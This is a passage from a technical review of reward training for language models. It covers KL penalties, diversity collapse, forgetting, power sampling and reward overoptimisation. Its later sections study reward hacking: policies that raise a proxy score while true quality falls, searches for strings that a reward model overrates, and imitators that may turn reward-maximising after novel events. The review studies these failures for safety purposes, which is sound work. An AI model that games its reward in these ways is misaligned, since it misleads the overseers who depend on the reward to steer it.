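The standard errors for the number of kinds are about 0.25, so only the last row suggests much gain in diversity. A measure based on differences in meaning showed no improvement over GRPO. In simulated drug design, the method found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than a leading algorithm.

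The adjusted target has a drawback when the reward is crude. If a checker tests only the final answer, a clear solution and a garbled one that happens to end correctly both count as good. The optimum gives them equal probability, even if the default policy made the clear one more likely. Because there are far more garbled texts than clear ones, a fully optimized policy would mostly produce garbled solutions. Training starts from fluent text, however, and may stop well before this matters.

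### Is expected reward to blame?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to how training proceeds. When an algorithm follows the gradient of expected reward, the push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Between two equally good outcomes, the likelier one receives the larger push, so its lead grows.

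Suppose the customer who values salad and curry equally adjusts one number per dish by following this gradient with no penalty. Salad starts out twice as likely as curry. It is about 5 times as likely once 90% of her orders are good, about 14 times at 99%, and about 43 times at 99.9%. The imbalance keeps growing as long as some of her orders are still bad.

Sinha and colleagues derive this result for expected reward alone. A penalty adds a pull towards the default, and after enough training salad would again be twice as likely as curry. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse but argue that developers have to tune it carefully. At β = 0.001 the pull is very weak, and training can end long before it has restored the balance. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy that training eventually reaches, while Sinha and colleagues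 describe how a network can move away from that policy during training.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training can miss the optimum of the penalized objective. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing 1 or 2. With an ordinary penalty for leaving the default, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so these runs missed it unless the base model almost never wrote the other number. With an adjusted reward, many runs wrote both numbers about equally often.

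A model can also lose diversity by chance. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that without a penalty this loss can continue after the model has stopped making mistakes. In the simple algorithm they analyse, each update reinforces whichever correct answer the model has just sampled, so random differences accumulate.

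Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by how often it occurs among the sampled responses. Under the stable policy, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward. They tested this on puzzles with many valid solutions, keeping a KL penalty in every method. Compared with GRPO, their method raised the share of valid solutions that the trained model could produce from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical formulas.

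Sinha and colleagues' results on drug design are harder to interpret, because much of the reported gain may come from an unusually weak baseline. On one task, the standard algorithm found one good molecule and theirs found 1,478. The standard algorithm had not found 100 good molecules in their test after 5,000 evaluations. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same algorithm on a task of the same name, with the same score threshold, it found 100 in only about 1,400 evaluations.

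The correction also requires a way to tell whether two responses are the same outcome, which is easy for molecules but difficult for essays. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) develops a related method for continuous outcomes, where exact repeats are rare.

### How strong the penalty should be

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty in a small network that had to find paths between points on a graph. They counted how many different correct paths it produced in 100 attempts. Without a penalty, the network reached perfect accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each. Further training reduced its accuracy on new problems. Stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

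How much a strong penalty reduces accuracy depends on the default. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty with replay, in which the model keeps practising correct solutions it has already found. The table gives results for a small Qwen model on two tasks, with β = 0.3.

| Task | Method | Diversity of correct answers | At least one right in eight attempts |
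|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The untrained model already had a diversity score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so penalizing departures from it worked well there. The same penalty ruined accuracy on MathIR.

The tilted formula shows how this can happen. With rewards of 1 and 0, a penalty of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. A model that is right half the time would become right 97% of the time. One that is right once in a thousand attempts would reach only 2.7%, which gives it about a 20% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts.

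A more selective penalty might avoid this trade-off. A model's responses become less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, but that loss of variety is harmless. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of variety among the right answers, and proposes penalising only changes in the right answers' relative probabilities. The model could then move from wrong answers to right ones without a penalty.

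The penalty can also stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained models on responses from copies of the network that were several updates old. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but a penalty of 0.005 kept them stable if the researchers used the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss. When the network learned from its own fresh responses, they found that weaker penalties gave better scores.

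### Keeping, dropping or resetting the default

Current training recipes differ on whether to include a penalty. According to Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, used a penalty weight of 0.001. Three later algorithms, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, omit the penalty because it may keep the model too close to its starting point. Lu and colleagues also omit it and call this common practice.

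With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty can hardly limit accuracy at the optimum. A model that starts out right 1% of the time needs to diverge from the default by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to be right every time, so the total penalty is 0.0046 against a reward of 1. If a penalty this weak does harm, it must do so during learning, for example through noisy or faulty gradients. In Lu and colleagues' tests on three small models, training with DAPO, which drops the penalty, gave accuracy 1 to 7 percentage points higher than training with GRPO and the penalty. DAPO also changes how far each update can move the model, so the test does not isolate the penalty's effect.

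Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the default with the current model. Zhang and colleagues use such resets in their method, and Shah and colleagues note that resets can close the performance gap between training with a penalty and training without one. If each round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same, k rounds multiply the original default by exp(kr/β), the same result as one round with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds with a penalty of 0.01 therefore produce the same model as one round with a penalty of 0.001. With resets, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but sets no fixed limit on how far it ends up from the base model.

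## Training without a penalty: how close models stay to their starting point

Several teams have trained networks on reward alone to test whether the networks stay near their default without a KL penalty. If they do, the free-energy model may describe something about learning itself.

### Reward training and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model that already follows instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. They gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example answers from another source. For mathematics, these were worked solutions from the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

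Training a model on a new task can damage its older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it with unrelated tests, such as common-sense questions for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. With reward training, scores on the new task rose while scores on the old ones hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning raised new-task scores by similar amounts but lowered the old ones. When the new task was mathematics, old scores dropped sharply even if the new score rose only a little.

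To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so that 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

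In the digit task, two perfect policies can lie at different distances from the default. Suppose that, for an even digit, the starting network gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. A network that gives each even label 20% is always right, and its divergence from the starting network is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. One set of supervised examples labelled every even digit 0. A network that learns this perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats.

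Shenfeld and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on "oracle" labels, drawn from whichever always-correct policy was closest to the starting network. This version forgot even less than the one trained on reward. In the digit task, at least, the advantage of reward training therefore comes from the policy it reaches, not from the algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues' measure, KL(π₀‖π), takes the divergence in the opposite direction from the free energy, so it averages over what the starting network π₀ does rather than what the new policy π does. Suppose the starting network gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and training cuts this to one in a million. The bounded agent's measure, KL(π‖π₀), is then 0.01 nats, and Shenfeld and colleagues' is 0.08. Theirs is more sensitive to behaviour that a network has dropped, which makes it a natural measure of forgetting. The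 choice of direction mattered little in the digit task, where the bounded agent's measure had an R² of 0.93.

### Learning from one's own outputs

Reward training differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain the result. The network learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions. Reinforcing only the network's own right answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, the standard algorithm, which also uses the wrong ones. When the right and wrong answers both came from outside the network, forgetting was about as high as with supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depends more on where the answers come from than on whether training includes wrong ones.

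Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from rejection sampling. If a network generates answers from the default policy and a checker discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers follow the default policy's distribution conditioned on being right. Of all policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the default, ln(1/p), where p is the default's success rate. They prove that if training repeats this filtering and refits the network each time, it converges to the closest always-right policy that the network can represent. They acknowledge that neural networks generally do not meet the conditions of the proof.

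Real training also takes small gradient steps instead of refitting the network fully, so it can end at a different policy. The restaurant customer, who likes salad and curry equally, can learn from her own choices by following the gradient of expected reward. By the time 99.9% of her orders are good, she orders salad about 43 times as often as curry and is 1.5 nats from her default. She would end up farther away, at 2.3 nats, if she learned from examples that all show curry. The closest policy that always orders a good dish is 1.2 nats away and keeps salad twice as likely as curry.

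### Old and new skills as separate peaks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B learned an arithmetic game, reward training raised its accuracy by 60 percentage points with no average loss on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 26 points and lowered accuracy on other tasks by 36 points. Their reward training normally included a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat, but removing it changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

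Their explanation concerns the shape of the starting policy. They simulated a policy as a curve that had to reach a new peak, for the new task, without leaving an old one. They compared two objectives, one for each direction of KL divergence, to represent reward training and supervised fine-tuning. A policy with a single peak had to leave its old position, and the reward objective lost slightly more of the old skill than the supervised one (0.70 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1). With two peaks, the reward objective moved one and left the other almost unchanged, while the supervised objective lost 0.12 of the old skill. Even with two peaks, the reward objective began to lose the old skill when the new task was far from anything the starting policy did.

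Two bell curves are a crude stand-in for a language model, but the reversal suggests that a model learning from its own outputs keeps its old skills only if its starting policy already does something close to the new task.

Chen and colleagues also tested the link between divergence and forgetting, and found a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. The table shows some of their results, with divergence measured in the same direction as in Shenfeld and colleagues' work.

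| Starting model and new task | Training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Starting model's own right answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Another model's right answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic game | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

On each task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in score. But divergence cannot predict forgetting across tasks, since 70.6 nats did no harm in one case and 3.0 nats lowered the score by 14 points in another.

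The second row conflicts with the rejection-sampling argument, by which a network trained on the starting model's own right answers should reach the closest always-right policy. The network instead moved further than GRPO and forgot much more, possibly because it made two passes over a fixed set of answers and overfit to them. Chen and colleagues saw little or no forgetting when they generated a new set from the current model before each pass. Apparently the network needs to keep learning from its current outputs, though not necessarily at every step.

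Neither explanation follows from the free-energy model. In that model each situation has its own policy, so learning new answers to chemistry questions would not change any other answers. A network forgets because the same weights produce every answer. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know how a large divergence on one task disrupts the others.

### What a right-or-wrong reward does to the default

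Some researchers go further and argue that reward training only sharpens the base model, making good answers more frequent without adding any that the base model could not already produce. The tilted policy provides a standard for judging this claim.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the default is right with probability p. Tilting multiplies the weight of every right answer by e^α and leaves the wrong ones alone, so after rescaling the success rate is

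p e^α / (p e^α + 1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and α = 3, e^α is about 20.1, so the rate is 2.01/(2.01 + 0.9), or 69%. The factor e^α is the same for every right answer, so their relative odds do not change. In the table, the default solves a problem by algebra 8% of the time and by geometry 2% of the time.

| α | Right by algebra | Right by geometry | Right in total | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
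| 0 | 8% | 2% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 4.6% | 23% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 55% | 14% | 69% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 75% | 19% | 94% | 1.96 |
| ∞ | 80% | 20% | 100% | 2.30 |

Tilting raises the success rate on every question that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A tilted model is therefore at least as likely as its base model to succeed within any given number of attempts.

Experiments have not always found this. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward-trained models often do better than their base models when each model has few attempts at a question, but can do worse when each has many (see the summary of the debate in Tomihari and Sato, 2026, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*). Exact tilting could not produce this result, though many researchers take it as evidence of sharpening. The trained models must have become less likely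 to answer some questions correctly. They may have lost rare right answers through the collapse in diversity that often accompanies reward training, or training on some questions may have made answers to others worse.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the opposite result the same year in *ProRL*. After prolonged reward training, their models could outperform the base models even when both had many attempts. This is evidence that Yue and colleagues' result is not a general limit on what reward training can do.

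The free-energy model has no sharp boundary between old and new abilities. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so tilting can in principle make almost any answer common. If the base model gives a certain proof once in a billion attempts, a model that always gives it has moved 20.7 nats from the base model. In practice the proof would be new, since nobody would have seen the base model write it. Random sampling would almost never find such a proof, but training on easier problems first might raise its probability, because the model uses the same weights for all the problems. The tilted formula, which treats each question separately, does not account for this effect.

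### The default's own probability as the reward

If reward training mainly sharpens, it might be possible to get the same gains without a reward. One proposal is to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power above 1 and rescales. Tomihari and Sato prove that this is a tilted policy. With the reward U(x) = ln Q(x), where Q is the default, the formula gives

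Q(x) exp(α ln Q(x)) / Z = Q(x)^(1+α) / Z.

The reward is the default's own log-probability, so each default probability is raised to the power 1 + α and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If α = 1, the customer who orders soup 70% of the time, salad 20% and curry 10% would order soup 91% of the time, salad 7% and curry 2%. She follows her habit more consistently, whether or not soup is the best dish.

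A language model's temperature setting can sharpen the choice of each token, but this produces a different distribution from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose an answer begins with A 40% of the time and then has only one possible continuation, and begins with B 60% of the time and then has three equally likely continuations. Squaring the probabilities of the first token and rescaling lowers A's share to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives 0.16 to the one that begins with A and 0.04 to each of the three that begin with B, so after rescaling A's share rises to 57%. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the two methods differ by a factor for each token that depends on its possible continuations. Calculating this factor exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation.

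*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates the power distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings chain. The model writes part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects the new version according to the model's own probabilities. The exponent is 4, which corresponds to α = 3. The table gives the accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
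|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it in coding, without any training or information about which answers were right. It also kept the base model's variety. With many attempts at each mathematics problem, it solved as many problems as the base model and more than the GRPO model. But it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A faster approximation by Ji and colleagues cut the delay by more than a factor of ten and matched or beat GRPO in several settings.

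These results show that much of the gain from reward training is available in the base model's probabilities. They are weaker evidence for the power distribution in particular, because lowering the temperature alone provided about three-quarters of the gain in mathematics.

### Training a model to match the sharpened default

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the approximate samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In their tests, the samplers mostly kept the candidates to which the model assigned the highest probability. Drawing several low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token often worked about as well.

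They therefore trained models to match the power distribution directly, again with an exponent of 4.

| Model and test | Low temperature | Likeliest of several answers | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.4% | 28.7% | 29.2% |
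| Qwen2.5-7B base model, MATH500 | 63.1% | 67.2% | Collapsed |

Training helped the Qwen instruct model but improved the Phi model little or not at all. The Qwen base model ended up giving very short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 100 tokens, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶. The approximate samplers avoided this problem only because they remained far from their target distribution.

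Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, got much better results with the same target. In their method, the model writes 16 candidate answers, and a frozen copy of the starting model determines how much the model learns from each. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by up to 23 percentage points over the untrained model at the same temperature. It was also 3.8 points higher than with GRPO from the same starting model and training budget, although GRPO used the right answers and their method did not. The budget was only 300 steps of two questions each, and GRPO learned nothing from questions where its sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

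The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues adjusted the weights so that stopping early gave an answer no advantage, and added a term that kept each token choice close to the starting model's at low temperature. The sharpening exponent they measured in their trained models was between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on the strength of that term, well below the target of 4. Talwar and colleagues found that a similarly mild exponent of 1.5 made the Qwen instruct model more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Partial sharpening therefore looks more useful than exactly matching a strongly sharpened default.

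### When likely answers are right

Sharpening by probability helps only if right answers tend to be more likely than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives one right answer 20% of the time and each of 16 wrong answers 5% of the time. An exponent of 4 raises its success rate from 20% to 94%. If instead the most likely answer is wrong and the other 16 are right, the same exponent cuts the success rate from 80% to 6%.

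Tomihari and Sato prove that, as the exponent in power sampling increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the default's log-probability. They also tried power sampling on a network with random weights. The sampled texts had higher probability under the network, but accuracy stayed at zero.

The best exponent also differs from question to question. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five exponents between 1 and 16 on 20 mathematics problems. The model did best on one problem with an exponent of 16, but was already perfect on another with an exponent of 2. Using an exponent of 4 for every problem gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best exponent for each.

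A checker avoids this difficulty because it scores right answers highly however unlikely they are. Power sampling can therefore imitate reward training where the base model's confidence is a good guide to correctness, as it often is in school mathematics. Its success there does not show that reward training works the same way on problems where the base model gives wrong answers high probability.

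### Why networks stay near without a penalty

Models trained without a penalty stay close to their starting point partly because developers stop training early. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on school mathematics with a wide range of settings and no penalty. Most ended within 0.3 nats per token of their starting point, which they link to small learning rates and early stopping. At about that distance, the models' helpfulness scores had nearly collapsed. Over a 200-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats, which is still a large departure. By comparison, a model that starts out right 10% of the time needs only 2.3 nats to be right every time.

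Reward training keeps a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does when both reach similar scores, and early stopping cannot explain this difference. The better explanation is that in reward training the network learns from its own current outputs. Experiments with different training methods support this directly, although the proof that training finds the closest solution depends on conditions that real networks do not meet.

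There is little evidence that limited computation keeps networks near their default. Supervised fine-tuning moves a network further than reward training does, even though it usually takes less computation because the network does not have to generate answers. Network size is not the limit either, since the same network can reach both policies.

However, the number of sampled answers limits training. Shenfeld and colleagues drew 64 answers per question. If the starting model is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 6% of these sets of 64 contain a right answer, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce in the rest. A large departure in nats then does require a long search, as it does for an agent that draws candidates from its default policy. The limit loosens as training raises the success rate, because right answers become easier to find.

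None of this amounts to a constant penalty per nat. A right-or-wrong reward with no penalty corresponds to infinite α, so the network should keep improving until it is always right. If training stops when a network that began at 10% is right 69% of the time, with the proportions among its right answers unchanged, an observer would infer that α is 3. After further training, the observer would infer a higher α, even though the network's resources had not changed.

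## When the reward is wrong: what staying near the default protects against

The free energy has no term for errors in the reward. Developers of language models can rarely measure what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. A policy can raise the proxy while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. A common reason to add a KL penalty is to prevent this. A reward model usually learns from outputs much like the default's, so its scores should be more reliable near the default.

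### The penalty as protection against an adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a mathematical argument for the penalty. They prove that maximising the free energy is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy P, and the adversary then subtracts an amount C(x) from the reward of each action. The adversary pays a price that grows exponentially with C(x), so the agent solves

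max over P, min over C, of Σ P(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + Σ Q(x) exp(αC(x)).

The adversary's best choice is C(x) = (1/α) ln[P(x)/Q(x)], up to an additive constant. This subtracts the most reward from the actions whose probability has risen most relative to the default.

The restaurant customer's default is 70% soup, 20% salad and 10% curry, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1, she orders them 35%, 27% and 37% of the time. Against this policy, the adversary adds 0.68 to the reward for soup and takes 0.32 from salad and 1.32 from curry. Every dish is then worth 0.68, her free energy, so she is indifferent between them. If she always ordered curry, the adversary could take 2.30 from its reward and leave her with −0.30.

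Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which errors the penalty covers. They are the changes for which

Σ Q(x) exp(αC(x)) ≤ 1.

After any such change, the policy's average reward is at least its free energy before the change. At α = 1, the adversary can lower the reward of curry by up to ln 10 (2.30) but that of soup by at most ln(1/0.7) (0.36), and it must raise the other rewards in return. A weaker penalty (a larger α) protects against a smaller set of errors.

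A reward that is too high for some actions and correct for the rest falls outside this set, but the same algebra gives a lower guarantee, the free energy minus (1/α) ln Σ Q(x) exp(αC(x)). Suppose curry is worth 1 but the customer still believes it is worth 2. She is guaranteed at least 0.53 and actually gets 0.65, while her default would have given her 0.30.

The guarantee suits a proxy that is accurate for common behaviour and less accurate for rare behaviour. But the allowed error grows only logarithmically as an action becomes rarer. For an action with a default probability of one in a million, the limit is 13.8/α. The theory does not imply that a real reward model's errors stay within such limits, so this has to be tested empirically.

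### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from its default. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive. The gold model chose between pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those choices. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

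Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain has disappeared at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats.

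Larger proxies gave higher gold scores that declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation but barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Reinforcement learning needed far more nats of KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to decline from it. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

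Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tried several penalty strengths. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It only made the gold score level off sooner, as if training had stopped early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and their algorithm also limited the size of each update. If the result holds more widely, the penalty is one way to stop training in time, but developers still need some measure of the true reward to know when to stop.

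Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary measurement error cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and under the default the true reward and the error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A tilted policy K nats from the default then raises the proxy by 2√K and the true reward by √K. At 9 nats, the proxy has risen by 6 and the true reward by only 3, but the true reward keeps rising as K grows.

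### How much divergence the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline in true reward and may have made it worse.

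Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy at most K nats from the default, chosen using M comparisons, can gain no more than

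σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data set a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

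They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons contained no noise. M and √M fitted far worse, but for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimise.

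The theorem explains why gains in true reward stop, but not why they reverse. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so moving further from the default never lowers the true reward on average. That average can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the comparisons allow. Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses, and they have not yet tested the law on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

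### Errors with heavy tails

A small divergence was safe in all these experiments, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it is not always safe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the default produces extreme values. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the default, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the default.

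Suppose the default's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. Its average is 2, and it exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. A new policy produces those outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise follows the default. Its divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

This raises the average proxy reward by at least 0.001 × 10,000, or 10. The actual increase is about 20, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000. Choosing rarer and more extreme outputs gives a larger gain at a smaller divergence.

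| Outputs made more likely | Default probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 20 |
| Reward above 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 200 |
| Reward above 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |

The free energy then has no maximum for any α above zero, because the sum Z in the tilted formula is infinite. If the true reward is light-tailed, policies this close to the default have almost the same true reward as the default, so the huge proxy gain is nearly all error. But if the true reward could be extremely negative, even a tiny divergence could do great harm.

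The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. An agent sampling from its default would need about 100 million draws to see one of the outputs in the first row. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, also prevents the problem. Kwa and colleagues note that capping a reward can cause other errors, for instance in a trading program that should account for very large losses.

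For light-tailed errors they prove a more reassuring result. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the tilted policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. (The proof also assumes that the proxy varies continuously.)

Independence is a strong assumption, as one of their examples shows. Let the true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is zero on average at every level of true reward. Yet a proxy score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an output that is really worth 10. As an agent selects for higher proxy scores, the average true reward levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give its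 limit as 0. The limit is in fact 1, because the selection still favours the best of the mediocre outputs.)

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. For random strings of tokens, Pythia's rewards also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35 nats.

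These results suggest that the catastrophic case did not apply to those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The results also don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors would not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there probably depended on the true reward, so outputs with large errors also tended to be bad. Gao and colleagues' reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

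### What an imitator cannot rule out

A KL penalty offers little protection if the default itself gives some probability to bad behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying near a base model does not ensure staying near what people would do, even though the model learns to predict what people write.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is very accurate by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

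Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the imitator updates the weights as it receives more data. For any program that imitates the person well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event happens and then maximises the reward. Until that event, no data can distinguish the two programs, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

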